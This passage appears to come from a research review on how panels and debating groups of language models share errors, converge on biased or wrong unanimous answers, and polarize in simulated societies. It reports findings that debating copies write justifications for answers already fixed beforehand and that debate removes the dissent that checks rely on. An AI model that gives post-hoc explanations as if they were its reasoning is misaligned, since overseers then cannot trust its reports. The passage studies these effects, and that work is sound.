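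Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven developers. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the most common verdict among 100 people. Kohli marked each model right or wrong on every pair of sentences and found an average correlation of 0.391 between the models' errors, so the effective number was

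9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With this correlation, no number of judges could supply more than about 2.6 effective votes, and five judges already supplied 1.96.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). Kohli calculates that independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. The models' unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the best single model (71.8%). Kohli calculates that a majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would be right on about 94%. On two similar tests, the best single model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

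Using models from different developers helped very little. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.389, compared with about 0.44 for models from the same developer. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the overall correlation to 0.456 and lowered the effective number to 1.94.

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. That comparison favours people, because the annotators' majority is the answer key. Kohli also draws each label at random from the pool of 100, so the estimate can't capture one person's consistent biases. Some of the models' "errors" may be minority readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models supplied only 2.67 effective votes.

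A group with a low effective number of votes can still be fairly accurate. Suppose all members share a misconception that makes them wrong on a fifth of all questions, and on the rest each member is independently right 75% of the time. Each member is then right 60% of the time overall, and the correlation between two members' errors is 0.375, close to Kohli's figure. However large the group, it has fewer than 2.7 effective votes. Yet the majority of a very large group would be right almost 80% of the time, compared with 65% for three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. Adding members cannot raise the group's accuracy above 80%, because they all share the misconception.

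A panel of judges can still be useful when its members tend to make the same mistakes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt checked labels for online products. Their votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge.

The number of effective votes also depends on what counts as an error. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended Kohli's comparison to 32 models and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes when they marked each verdict right or wrong. When they instead compared the spread of the models' verdicts with the spread of human verdicts, the 32 models reproduced the range of human opinion about as well as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.8 people would. This second comparison is more useful where people reasonably disagree, because it doesn't treat every minority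 view as a mistake.

### How discussion makes errors more alike

To measure what discussion adds, Batra and colleagues assembled 2,400 questions: 800 on knowledge and reasoning, 800 on values and moral judgment, and 800 on safety, such as whether to refuse a dangerous request. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer, which is sometimes an expected behaviour rather than a fact. The other 700 include dilemmas such as whether a school should group pupils by ability if this raises average results but widens the gap between the strongest and weakest pupils.

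The experiments used three small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the main debates, three copies of one model debated for three rounds, with a reflection control for comparison. The table covers multiple-choice questions with a reference answer. The accuracy and unanimity rows include only those questions on which a program could read every copy's first and last answers.

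| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy after debate, compared with a vote on first answers (points) | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers after debate, compared with reflection (points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Effective votes after debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Effective votes after reflection | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |

The accuracy gains are small, and Llama's is within the margin of error. Unanimous errors increased much more clearly, from 6.6% of questions under reflection to 9.8% under debate for Qwen, and from 11.8% to 19.2% for Llama.

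Debate can make unanimous errors more common without changing the accuracy of the majority verdict, because a lone dissenter tends to switch to the majority's answer. Suppose three copies of a model split two to one on 100 questions, with the majority right on 60 and the dissenter right on the other 40. If every dissenter switches, the majority verdict is still right on 60 questions, and the average copy's accuracy rises from 53% to 60%. But the group is now unanimously wrong on 40 questions, whereas before the debate it was divided on all of them.

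Real debates came fairly close to this. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the starting majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. When the starting majority was wrong, all the copies ended up on that wrong answer 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama under reflection. Qwen's unanimity increased most on moral trade-offs and public policy, where there is no answer key for judging whether the dissenters were right to change their answers.

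The trend continued when Batra and colleagues ran twelve rounds of debate on 600 of the questions. Among groups whose members disagreed at first, 94% to 99% were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% under reflection. When these groups answered questions that had a reference answer, the three debating copies amounted to only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for the reflecting copies. Most groups stopped changing their answers after the first round.

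A group can be more accurate than a single member even when a debate leaves it with only one effective vote. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) gives an example in which five voters err independently, each 30% of the time, and then all adopt the majority's answer. Their votes are now perfectly correlated, so they count as one effective vote, but the group is wrong only 16.3% of the time because the shared answer draws on five independent ones. The agreement after the exchange adds no evidence beyond the original vote. Someone who saw only the final answers could not tell whether the original vote was five to nothing or three to two.

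### When the answer changes

In debate transcripts, a copy of the model usually reads the others' messages, works through the problem and announces a new answer, as if the reasoning had led to the change. Batra and colleagues tested whether it had. They took every response in which a copy had changed its answer, cut it off before the first word of reasoning, and checked which option the model already rated most probable.

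For Qwen, that option matched the copy's new answer in 65.4% of changes during debate but only 22.3% of changes during reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. So in roughly half to two-thirds of the changes during debate, the new answer was already the leading option before the copy had written any justification. Writing could have reversed that initial preference, but such reversals must have been rare, because copies that kept their old answer had almost always favoured it from the start.

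The copies may still have responded to the other members' reasoning as they read it. Batra and colleagues measured how far different parts of a message shifted Qwen toward the other member's answer. The bare answer multiplied the odds that a copy would choose that answer over its own by about 1.8, while the reasoning without its final answer line multiplied them by about 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect. Some of that influence may come from the answer, however, since an argument usually makes its conclusion plain even without the last line.

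The test also records only which option a copy favors, so a copy that slightly prefers its new answer counts the same as one that is certain. In debate, 35% to 51% of the answer changes were not yet fixed when the copies began to write, so written reasoning may have mattered in those cases.

Two further checks on Qwen gave mixed results. Inserting neutral filler before the forced answer barely changed the gap between debate and reflection, so the result does not depend on how much text comes before the answer. Inserting the model's reasoning about an unrelated question shrank the gap from 43 points to under 5. But most of the drop came from the reflection run, where the share of answers already fixed rose from about 22% to 48%, and it isn't obvious why irrelevant reasoning would do this.

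Models often form an answer early outside debate too, but this depends heavily on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large models trained to reason at length. The models' final answers were often detectable near the start of their reasoning on questions that mostly required recall, but emerged gradually on harder science questions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that an immediate answer matched a model's usual final answer on 67% of forecasting questions. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), by contrast, models that eventually answered correctly had the right answer after their first step less than 5% of the time.

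Batra and colleagues found a similar dependence on subject. When Qwen changed its answer to a simple factual question during debate, the new answer was already fixed in every case. For moral trade-offs and questions about ethical theories, it was already fixed in 75% to 78% of cases. The explanation a model writes after changing a moral verdict is therefore weak evidence of why the verdict changed.

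The supposed source of a message also affected its influence. In a separate test, Batra and colleagues described the other member as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The track record mattered more than the title in all three models, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a member with no description. When the researchers labeled another member's response as the copy's own earlier opinion, without changing the text, the copy gave it much more weight. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt made almost no difference.

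### How one round removes disagreement

Disagreement is useful because it shows which verdicts to check. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* measured how quickly debate removes it. Seven models from seven providers judged whether short programs were correct, and a full set of tests established the true answer. The models first voted separately. In each of three later rounds, every model read the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of the reasoning for each.

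The main results cover 291 programs on which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round. The judges were unanimous on 39.5% of these programs before the debate, 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three. The accuracy of the majority verdict rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22 programs, and no judge dissented on any of them.

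The experiment then added an outside check, which ran a fifth of the tests and replaced one judge's vote with the result. Replacing one vote can change the majority among seven judges only if they are split four to three. Ten programs had such a split before the debate, two after one round, and none after that. When the check replaced each judge in turn on all 291 programs, it changed the verdict in 8 of 2,037 cases before the debate, each time for the better. After one round, it changed none.

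Those eight cases involved only two programs, so they could have reduced the check's benefit only slightly. The loss of dissent matters more, because dissent had marked two-thirds of the errors. A check that can overrule the whole panel could still correct a unanimous mistake, but the votes would no longer show where to use it. Overruling only close votes before the debate raised accuracy by 0.69 points, whereas overruling any verdict after the debate, with no dissent to narrow the search, lowered it by 0.34 points.

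Most of the agreement came from reconsideration. The judges' first votes were unanimous on 43.2% of the 280 programs with complete results for every comparison. Unanimity rose to 83.6% when judges took a second look without any information about the others, to about 90% when they saw the others' real verdicts without the reasoning, and to about 94% after the full exchange. The displayed verdicts determined which way most judges moved. When judges instead saw random verdicts with stock justifications, unanimity rose only to 78.2%, but 89.5% of the judges who changed their minds moved toward the random majority.

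That seems to conflict with Batra and colleagues' finding that copies remained fairly independent under reflection. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The code judges had only two possible verdicts and ran at a temperature of 0, which minimizes random variation, while Batra and colleagues' copies ran at 1.0. Their 36% figure also covers only questions on which the copies initially disagreed. The copies' independence after a second look evidently depends on the models and the task.

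The 291 programs were also easier than the original 600. The experiment dropped a program whenever a judge's verdict was unreadable, which happened mostly on contested cases. Of the programs dropped after the first round, 31% had started with a four-to-three split, compared with 4% of those that remained. One judge was involved in most of the failures. Without that judge, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. A smaller test on mathematics problems gave a similar result. Unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2%, and unanimous errors rose from one to seven out of 141.

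### When adopting another answer helps

Conformity can also correct mistakes, and Hao and colleagues found that it did so more often than it caused them. Of the switches that met their definition of conformity, 349 were corrections, 295 went from right to wrong, and 316 went from one wrong answer to another. Their copies of GPT-4o also changed many answers through reflection alone, so much of the change in a debate is not conformity.

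Those raw counts understate the benefit, because others can correct a copy only if at least one of them has the right answer. Among wrong copies that had kept their answer under reflection, 49.2% were in groups where no other member was right, and only 11.3% faced a correct majority. Hao and colleagues therefore compared right copies with wrong copies that had at least one correct member in their group, and adjusted for how many other members shared each copy's answer. When copies saw only the others' choices, 33.1% of the wrong ones switched to the right answer and 24.4% of the right ones switched to a wrong answer. When they also saw the others' reasoning, the figures were 40.4% and 32.1%.

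The advantage did not extend to copies that were alone in holding the right answer. They switched to another member's wrong answer 68% of the time after seeing only the others' choices, and 96% of the time after reading their reasoning. There were only 98 such cases, but holding out matters most when no other member has the right answer.

Model copies that started with a wrong answer were much more likely to correct it when they saw mostly right answers than when they saw only one. In a controlled test, Hao and colleagues showed each copy four answers and varied how many were right. When none were right, 5.6% of the copies ended up correct. This rose to 14.0% with one right answer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

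False reasoning could also persuade models. For another test, Hao and colleagues chose cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. It adopted a wrong answer 64.4% of the time when one other member merely stated it, and 87.0% when that member gave a plausible but mistaken argument for it. The other two models they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, were harder to mislead, but they also adopted the wrong answer more often when it came with an argument than when it was merely stated.

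Reading the others' reasoning helped individual copies more than reflection did, but it did not make the majority more accurate. On the disputed questions, the average copy was right 42.2% of the time after reflection and 45.9% after reading the others' reasoning. Over all 4,900 questions, majority accuracy was 77.35% either way, because the full exchange corrected 107 majority verdicts that were wrong after reflection and made 107 correct ones wrong. The exchange also used 57% more tokens than reflection.

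Hao and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and tests, eight combinations in all. In every combination, corrections were at least as common as harmful switches, but only the main GPT-4o experiment had enough cases to rule out that the two were equally common. They also gave a prompt encouraging independence to the fifth of copies that seemed most likely to follow others. These copies made fewer harmful switches but also fewer corrections, and their accuracy did not detectably improve.

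## How can a slight shared leaning become a near-unanimous position?

Copies of one model tend to share its slight preferences. If a model picks option A 55% of the time, a group of its copies will more often than not start with a majority for A. Once the copies read each other's answers, that majority makes each copy more likely to pick A, so the next round starts with a larger majority. This can continue until nearly every copy picks A, or it can stop after a slight shift. A physics model of magnets gives the condition for each outcome.

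### The magnet model

Each atom in a magnet acts like a small compass needle that points either up or down. Neighbouring needles tend to align, an outside field can favour one direction, and heat flips needles at random. To model opinions, researchers replace the needles with people or language models and the two directions with two options. Each member has a leaning of its own (h) and a pull toward the others' choices (J), and it chooses with some randomness. The parameter b is the inverse of that randomness, so when b is high, members almost always pick the option that the leaning and the pull together favour.

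Let m be the share of the group choosing A minus the share choosing B. It runs from -1, where everyone picks B, to +1, where everyone picks A. If every member reads all the latest choices and then chooses again, the average result is

m(t+1) = tanh[b(J m(t) + h)].

The function tanh is S-shaped. Its output nearly equals its input when the input is close to zero, and it flattens out at -1 for large negative inputs and +1 for large positive inputs.

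Suppose J = 1 and h = 0.05. With b = 2, a member answering alone picks A about 55% of the time, because tanh(2 × 0.05) is about 0.10. The table follows two groups that start evenly split, one with low noise and one with high noise.

| Round | m (b = 2) | Support for A | m (b = 0.5) | Support for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 55% | 0.02 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 65% | 0.04 | 52% |
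| 3 | 0.59 | 80% | 0.04 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 93% | 0.05 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 97% | 0.05 | 52% |

The low-noise group settles near m = 0.97, which is about 98% support for A. The high-noise group stays near 52%.

Close to an even split, tanh makes almost no difference, so m(t+1) is roughly bJ × m(t) + bh. Each round multiplies the existing majority by bJ and then adds the members' own leaning again. Below the threshold of bJ = 1, the majority inherited from earlier rounds keeps shrinking, and the total levels off at bh/(1 − bJ), or 0.05 in the high-noise group. Above the threshold, the majority grows every round until it reaches the flat part of the tanh curve. If the group starts evenly split, h determines which option gains.

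Noise also makes a lone member's choices more random. With b = 0.5, a lone member picks A only 51% of the time, so the two groups in the table didn't start with equally strong preferences. Raising h to 0.2 in the noisy group brings its lone members back to 55%. That group still settles at only about 60%, compared with 98% for the other group, and this gap comes from the interaction between members.

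### Measuring the pull of a majority

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; later published in *Science Advances*) tested whether language models respond to a majority in this way. Groups chose between two meaningless labels, the letters k and z. At each step, a program picked one member at random, showed it all the other members' current choices, and asked which letter it wanted to support. The member saw no reasons for those choices and wasn't shown its own previous choice. The researchers also swapped the letters at random, which cancelled any slight preference for one of them and kept h close to zero.

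Nine of the ten models followed the same curve. The probability of choosing the first option was

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where β, the "majority force", plays the part of bJ. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, and sometimes went against a small majority. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, whereas Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

A β just above 1 produces a majority but not unanimity, because members still sometimes switch away from the majority. In a unanimous group, each member does so with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)). When β is 2, this is 1.8%, or about one dissenter in a group of 50 and 18 in a group of 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group can reach full agreement in a reasonable time only if β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of its size, which is about 2.0 for 50 members and 3.5 for 1,000.

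For most models, β also fell as the group grew, which limited the size of group that could agree. The limit was about 30 members for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the required β at 1,000, the largest size tested. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement and attributed the limit to models' difficulty in telling which side is ahead from a long list. Members recognized a majority of 75% to 25% at every group size, but a narrow majority became harder to detect as the list got longer.

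The method in these experiments worked only with meaningless labels. When the researchers used "yes" and "no" instead, the models preferred "yes" so strongly that swapping the labels no longer cancelled the preference. Questions of value nearly always have meaningful options, so h matters there.

### When a starting majority outweighs the leaning

A follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), reintroduced the leaning. It tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as rehabilitative against punitive justice, capitalism against socialism, and cats against dogs. The same curve fitted almost all combinations of model and opinion pair with m + h in place of m, where h measures how far the model favoured one side.

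The equation predicts that the low-noise group from the table can become almost unanimous for B, even though each member would slightly prefer A if asked alone. If 60% of members start on B, support for B rises to 65% after one round, 72% after two and 83% after three, and it ends near 97%. The tipping point is about 55%, and any larger starting majority for B will grow.

A strong enough leaning removes this possibility. A majority against the group's leaning can last only if β is above 1 and h is smaller than

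√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

which is about 0.27 when β is 2.

The experiments matched this well. Fifty copies of Gemma 3 27B, evenly split at the start between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", consistently moved to "gender self-identification". When 70% started on "biological sex classification", some runs ended there and others moved to "gender self-identification". When 90% started there, virtually all runs ended there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model always ended up favouring renewable energy, whatever the starting split. A majority against the model's own leaning could last for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

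So the same model can show group polarization on one question and directional drift on another. The final position on energy reflects the model's leaning, but on gender classification it may mostly reflect who happened to hold which view at the start. De Marzo and colleagues also found that rephrasing the prompt could move an opinion pair across the boundary.

They call a group "misaligned" when it settles against its members' leaning. The term describes an inconsistency, not a morally worse outcome, since a group that follows its members' leaning could be just as mistaken.

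In this second set of experiments, larger groups were at least as prone to follow a majority as smaller ones. For three newer models, β stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 members, while the leaning tended to weaken. The larger model in a family also usually had the higher β, though the difference was large only for Qwen2.5.

### Investment advice and judging

In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) looked for the same effect in two tasks more realistic than choosing between two labels, using the debate procedure of Du and colleagues. In the first, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano each proposed how to invest $10,000 in a diversified portfolio and revised their proposals over seven rounds. Okawa measured bias as the share of the money that went into US assets. In the second, six copies of GPT-3.5 or six of GPT-4 compared an answer from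 GPT-3.5 with one from GPT-4 and judged which was better, so a judge could show bias by favouring its own model's answer. Okawa used 148 pairs of answers for this task, with human ratings as the reference.

Okawa varied the sampling temperature (the randomness of the models' answers) and treated b as its inverse. At a temperature of 0.1, the slight bias of the first round became a biased consensus within one or two rounds. Groups at 0.8 or 1.4 were less prone to this. Low temperatures were also associated with lower investment returns and less accurate judging, but the returns cover only about five weeks, too short a period to say much about a portfolio.

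However, a lower temperature makes members follow both the majority and their own preferences more consistently, so comparing temperatures doesn't isolate the effect of interaction. In the magnet model with h = 0.05, an isolated member picks A 55% of the time at b = 2 and 73% of the time at b = 10. The rise in bias from the first round to the next is better evidence of interaction, although some of it could come from members reconsidering on their own.

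The original De Marzo experiments also found no substantial difference between temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because temperature can change a choice only when the model gives both options a fair amount of probability, and it may not do so when a list shows a clear majority. Still, the disagreement means that b needs to be measured for each model and task, and that raising the temperature won't reliably protect a committee.

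To test the theory more closely, Okawa used two tasks with no right answer. Groups chose between the symbols O and I, or assigned a job such as coordinating a security detail to either Jane or John. Okawa could strengthen or weaken the members' preference by adjusting the probability of a particular word. Weak preferences turned into nearly unanimous choices at low temperatures but not at high ones.

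The change between the two was gradual, as the theory predicts for small groups. The equation describes an average, and a real group of N members deviates from it by roughly 1/√N. With 11 members that is about 0.3 on the scale of m, which is enough to carry a group just below the threshold to a strong majority or to keep a group just above it from reaching one. With 1,000 members it is about 0.03, and the threshold is sharp. For a typical committee of three to ten models, the chance of lock-in therefore rises gradually across the threshold, and lock-in can happen even below it.

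Okawa also estimated each model's pull toward the others from how its choices changed between rounds. On the Jane and John task, DeepSeek-V3's pull was the strongest, Llama's was also positive, and the GPT models' were negative. If GPT models don't follow the majority on this task, conformity can hardly explain why groups of GPT-4.1 Nano became nearly unanimous on it at low temperatures. Their own preferences, sharpened by the low temperature, are a more likely explanation.

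#### Mixing different members

A group whose members respond differently to each other's choices should end up less unanimous, because the average of several different response curves is flatter than a single steep one. Suppose half the members of the low-noise group ignore the others and keep picking A 55% of the time. The whole group then settles at about 71% for A instead of 98%.

Okawa compared groups of three copies of one model with groups containing one each of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. As the built-in preference varied from one option to the other, the final m ranged from -0.7 to 0.5 in the uniform groups and from -0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed groups. Mixing only the temperatures had less effect. In the investment task, a group with temperatures of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 had a bias score of 0.898, compared with 0.918 for a group all at 1.5. In the judging task, the corresponding scores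 were 0.876 and 0.895. Neither difference is clearly larger than chance would produce.

Mixing models works best when their leanings differ, but these are often similar. Across the 100 opinion pairs in the De Marzo follow-up, most models' leanings were positively correlated, much as their errors are. A mixed committee may therefore still drift toward much the same position, but more slowly.

### How group size changes the result

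In the magnet model, an evenly split group whose members have a fixed leaning can only move toward the option they prefer. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that groups can also develop a preference no member had, or reverse the one they started with.

Their members played a naming game. At each meeting, two randomly paired members each picked one of two words without knowing the other's choice. If the words matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each member remembered its last five meetings. No member saw the whole group or was told to seek general agreement, yet the groups nearly always ended up using one word.

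Running thousands of language models at once is expensive, so the researchers simulated large groups instead. With five meetings and two words, there are 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, drew from those probabilities to simulate the groups, and checked that the results agreed with groups of real models. They did this for four models and eleven pairs of words with social associations, such as "man" and "woman".

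In groups of 24, interaction magnified an existing preference for "Mexican" over "American". It also created a preference for "African" over "White" in models that had been neutral, and reversed a preference for "straight" over "gay", so that groups settled on "gay".

Memory can produce the last two results. The researchers measured each model's individual preference before its first meeting, but its later choices also depend on its history. Suppose a model picks A 55% of the time on its first turn, repeats A after a successful match 80% of the time, and repeats B after a successful match 95% of the time. A is more common at the start, but B will tend to overtake it because models are more likely to repeat B after a match. Testing the model alone with an empty memory would measure only the initial 55% preference for A.

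Larger groups were more predictable. When copies of GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three members, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and practically every run with 1,000. Small groups often lock in a majority that arose by chance. As with voting, chance matters less in a large group, so the outcome follows whichever way the underlying process pushes. If each member independently picks A 55% of the time, a group of five starts with a majority for B in 41% of cases, and a group of 1,001 in less than 0.1%.

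The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a developer who tested one copy or a group of three would have missed it. Results also didn't carry over between models. All four had nearly the same individual tendency when choosing between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

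This seems to conflict with the finding that large groups of older models couldn't agree. The results differ because members in the original De Marzo experiments had to read a list that grew with the group. In the naming game, a member deals with one partner at a time, so its task is equally easy in a group of ten or ten thousand.

Flint and colleagues also ran a version in which members gave short justifications for their choices. Groups still developed new preferences, which were stronger in larger groups. It is unclear whether reversals also survive a fuller conversation. The word pairs carry social meaning, but choosing a word to match a partner isn't a moral judgment, and the researchers make no claim about which outcomes are better.

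### Groups that exchange reasons

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran 9,600 groups of 32 members who argued for their positions over eight rounds, using GPT-4o-mini and three small open models. The questions were 40 competition mathematics problems with two possible answers and 20 political statements to agree or disagree with, such as that mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy. For the mathematics questions, each member had seen the worked solution to a different problem. For the political statements, each had the profile of a different person, including political alignment and personality.

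The researchers used a fixed network to determine who could write to whom, and labelled each connection friendly or unfriendly. In every round they sampled each member's vote five times and averaged the results to get an opinion between -1 and +1. The member then wrote a short message stating its position and one reason, and read its connections' messages in two separate inboxes.

Five samples per vote let El and colleagues distinguish a group that is unsure from one that is divided. They tracked the average opinion and conviction, which is the average of the squared opinions. If half the members are at 0.2 and half at -0.2, the average opinion is 0 and conviction is 0.04. If half are at 1 and half at -1, the average is still 0, but conviction is 1. They call the unsure state indifference and the divided state polarization, although the divided state is a split and not group polarization.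 In the third state, consensus, conviction is high and the average is far from 0.

Most groups began in the indifference regime. Conviction then rose for all four models on both kinds of question, and the share of groups in consensus grew steadily. Only the trend in these shares is informative, because the researchers chose the regime boundaries to make each regime about equally common over a whole run.

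On mathematics, the rising conviction mostly favored correct answers. For every model, more groups switched from a wrong majority to a right one than the reverse. These switches are measured from the vote before any messages, so part of the gain may come from the models reconsidering the problem.

On the political statements, three of the four models drifted to the right, meaning that their majorities were more likely to switch from left to right than from right to left. The number of such switches depends partly on where groups begin, since a group can only leave the left if it starts there, and 20 statements is a small sample of politics. Still, a group that had become surer of a political position looked much like one that had become surer of a correct answer, so an observer could not tell from the group's conviction which had happened.

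Some groups lost their initial majority and ended in a split or with the opposite majority. These outcomes were not rare, and they reached 11–12% for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B.

The researchers then fitted a version of the magnet model in which each connection has its own weight. A friendly neighbour's weight was between 0.99 and 3.03, depending on the model and the type of question. An unfriendly neighbour's weight was positive in six of the eight combinations of the two, although it should have been negative, pushing the member away. Members mostly moved slightly toward the views of neighbours labelled unfriendly, and only GPT-4o-mini on political statements clearly moved away from them. Without repulsion, two opposed camps can't easily stay apart, which helps to explain why consensus was more common than splitting.

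On mathematics, friendly neighbours also had more influence when their answer was right than when it was wrong. For GPT-4o-mini, the terms were 2.29 for right answers and 1.98 for wrong ones, and the other models showed gaps in the same direction. The counting model of debate leaves out this advantage for right answers.

The fitted model predicted a member's next position on new questions with 75–86% accuracy, on a measure where assuming that nobody changes scores 50%. When the model predicted all eight rounds from the starting opinions, accuracy fell to 61–77%, against 53–65% for assuming no change. Reruns of the same group, with identical members, network and question, often ended differently, so the model is better at forecasting how common each outcome will be than at predicting what a given committee will decide.

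### Where the magnet model falls short

Reducing a discussion to two options rules out compromise and new proposals, which may be the best results a discussion can have on many questions of value. Okawa extends the equations to any fixed number of options, but the options still have to exist beforehand. The fitted model in *Physics of Agents* also leaves out the content of the messages, so it can capture that correct neighbours are more persuasive but can't explain why.

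Most of these members had very little memory. In the De Marzo experiments, a member couldn't see its own last choice, so it had no earlier position to defend. In *Physics of Agents*, a member saw only the latest messages. A member with a full record of the discussion might keep a minority view for longer, or it might treat the same majority as new evidence in every round.

Agreement isn't guaranteed either. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer asked groups to settle on a number when no member had a stake in which one. The groups often failed, mostly because they stalled or ran out of time, and larger groups failed more. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), members chose between red and blue, and local communication shrank the largest connected group of one colour for most open models. Llama 3 8B was one of the exceptions, and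 its largest groups under local communication were red every time. Even in the naming game, large groups of Llama never settled on either "old" or "young".

Nearly all the evidence comes from small or older models. El and colleagues checked newer ones once, in groups of 64 split evenly between GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their fitted model predicted the next position about as well as before, with 82% accuracy on political statements and 80% on mathematics.

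## Do simulated populations of models polarize on political questions?

In the political discussions that El and colleagues ran, groups became more confident in their positions, and three of the four models drifted to the right. In other simulations of political argument, the models split into two opposed camps, drifted to the left, or ended close to where they started. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers gave the models different instructions and different partners, and used "polarization" for different measurements.

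### Two early simulations

Chuang and colleagues, whose personas abandoned the belief that global warming is a hoax, tested a true and a false claim on each of 15 topics with known answers from science, history and common sense. Ten GPT-3.5 personas started evenly spread from -2 (rejecting the claim) to +2 (accepting it). They finished at an average of -1.33 on the false claims and +0.52 on the true ones, so they moved toward the accepted answer in both cases, but much further when the claim was false. Both averages would result if the personas shifted about 0.9 toward the truth and about 0.4 toward rejecting any claim, true or false. The shift toward rejection may come from the wording, since every prompt attributed its claim to a "Theory XYZ".

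The researchers then instructed the personas to believe only information that supported their views and to dismiss the rest. This raised the final spread (the standard deviation) from 0.60 to 1.24 on false claims and from 0.66 to 1.52 on true ones. Chuang and colleagues describe the result as fragmentation, but the instruction mostly preserved existing disagreement. The personas had started with a spread of 1.49, and two equal camps at opposite ends of the scale would have a spread of 2.11.

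In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*, Ohagi (2024) found that agents moved to the extremes without such an instruction. The two topics were whether AI should have human rights and whether students with a master's degree should take a doctorate or find a job. Each of the 100 agents started with a position from -2 to +2 and a short reason for it, with equal numbers at every position. In each of ten turns, every agent read the opinions of five others and restated its own.

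A formula selected those five. For a member at position s on the positive side, a possible partner at position s′ had a weight of

1 / (1 + e^(−α(s′ − s))),

and the rule for the negative side was the mirror image. A higher α means more contact with allies who are more extreme. At the start, with α = 1, these weights give a member at +1 about 44% of its partners from +2 and only 3% from -2.

With α = 0.5, most groups converged on a single position. With α = 1, GPT-4 groups discussing in English ended up at both extremes on both topics, and on the doctorate question they did so even at α = 0.5. GPT-3.5 groups converged on recommending a doctorate at both values of α. Ohagi also found large effects from the number of partners, the starting distribution of opinions, the members' personas, and whether members gave reasons.

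Ohagi found that a member's new position depended on its old position and on the average of the positions it had just read. This explains the movement outward, since members that average in this way will become more extreme if a program keeps showing them more extreme positions from their own side. The experiment shows how these models respond to a closed group, but not whether they would form one.

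### Members that choose their own partners

Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, let the members of each population choose their own partners. Each population had 1,000 members, all GPT-3.5 in the main runs, and discussed party allegiance, gun control or an abortion ban. Each member started with one of five positions (left, moderate left, neutral, moderate right or right) and had no age, occupation or other background.

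In each round, a member wrote down its reasons for its position. It then decided whether to talk to an existing contact or a random stranger, and wrote a message to persuade that partner. After that, it reconsidered its position based on the messages it had received. A conversation created a link that the member could use again, so the members' choices shaped the network.

The neutral share of the population fell from 40% to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control, and the other members formed a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp. Members increasingly talked to their own side, until between 48.5% and 88.3% of conversations took place within a camp, depending on the issue. They also described their own camp more favourably, without being prompted to be loyal. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, likewise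 found that language models on a social platform tend to connect with similar models.

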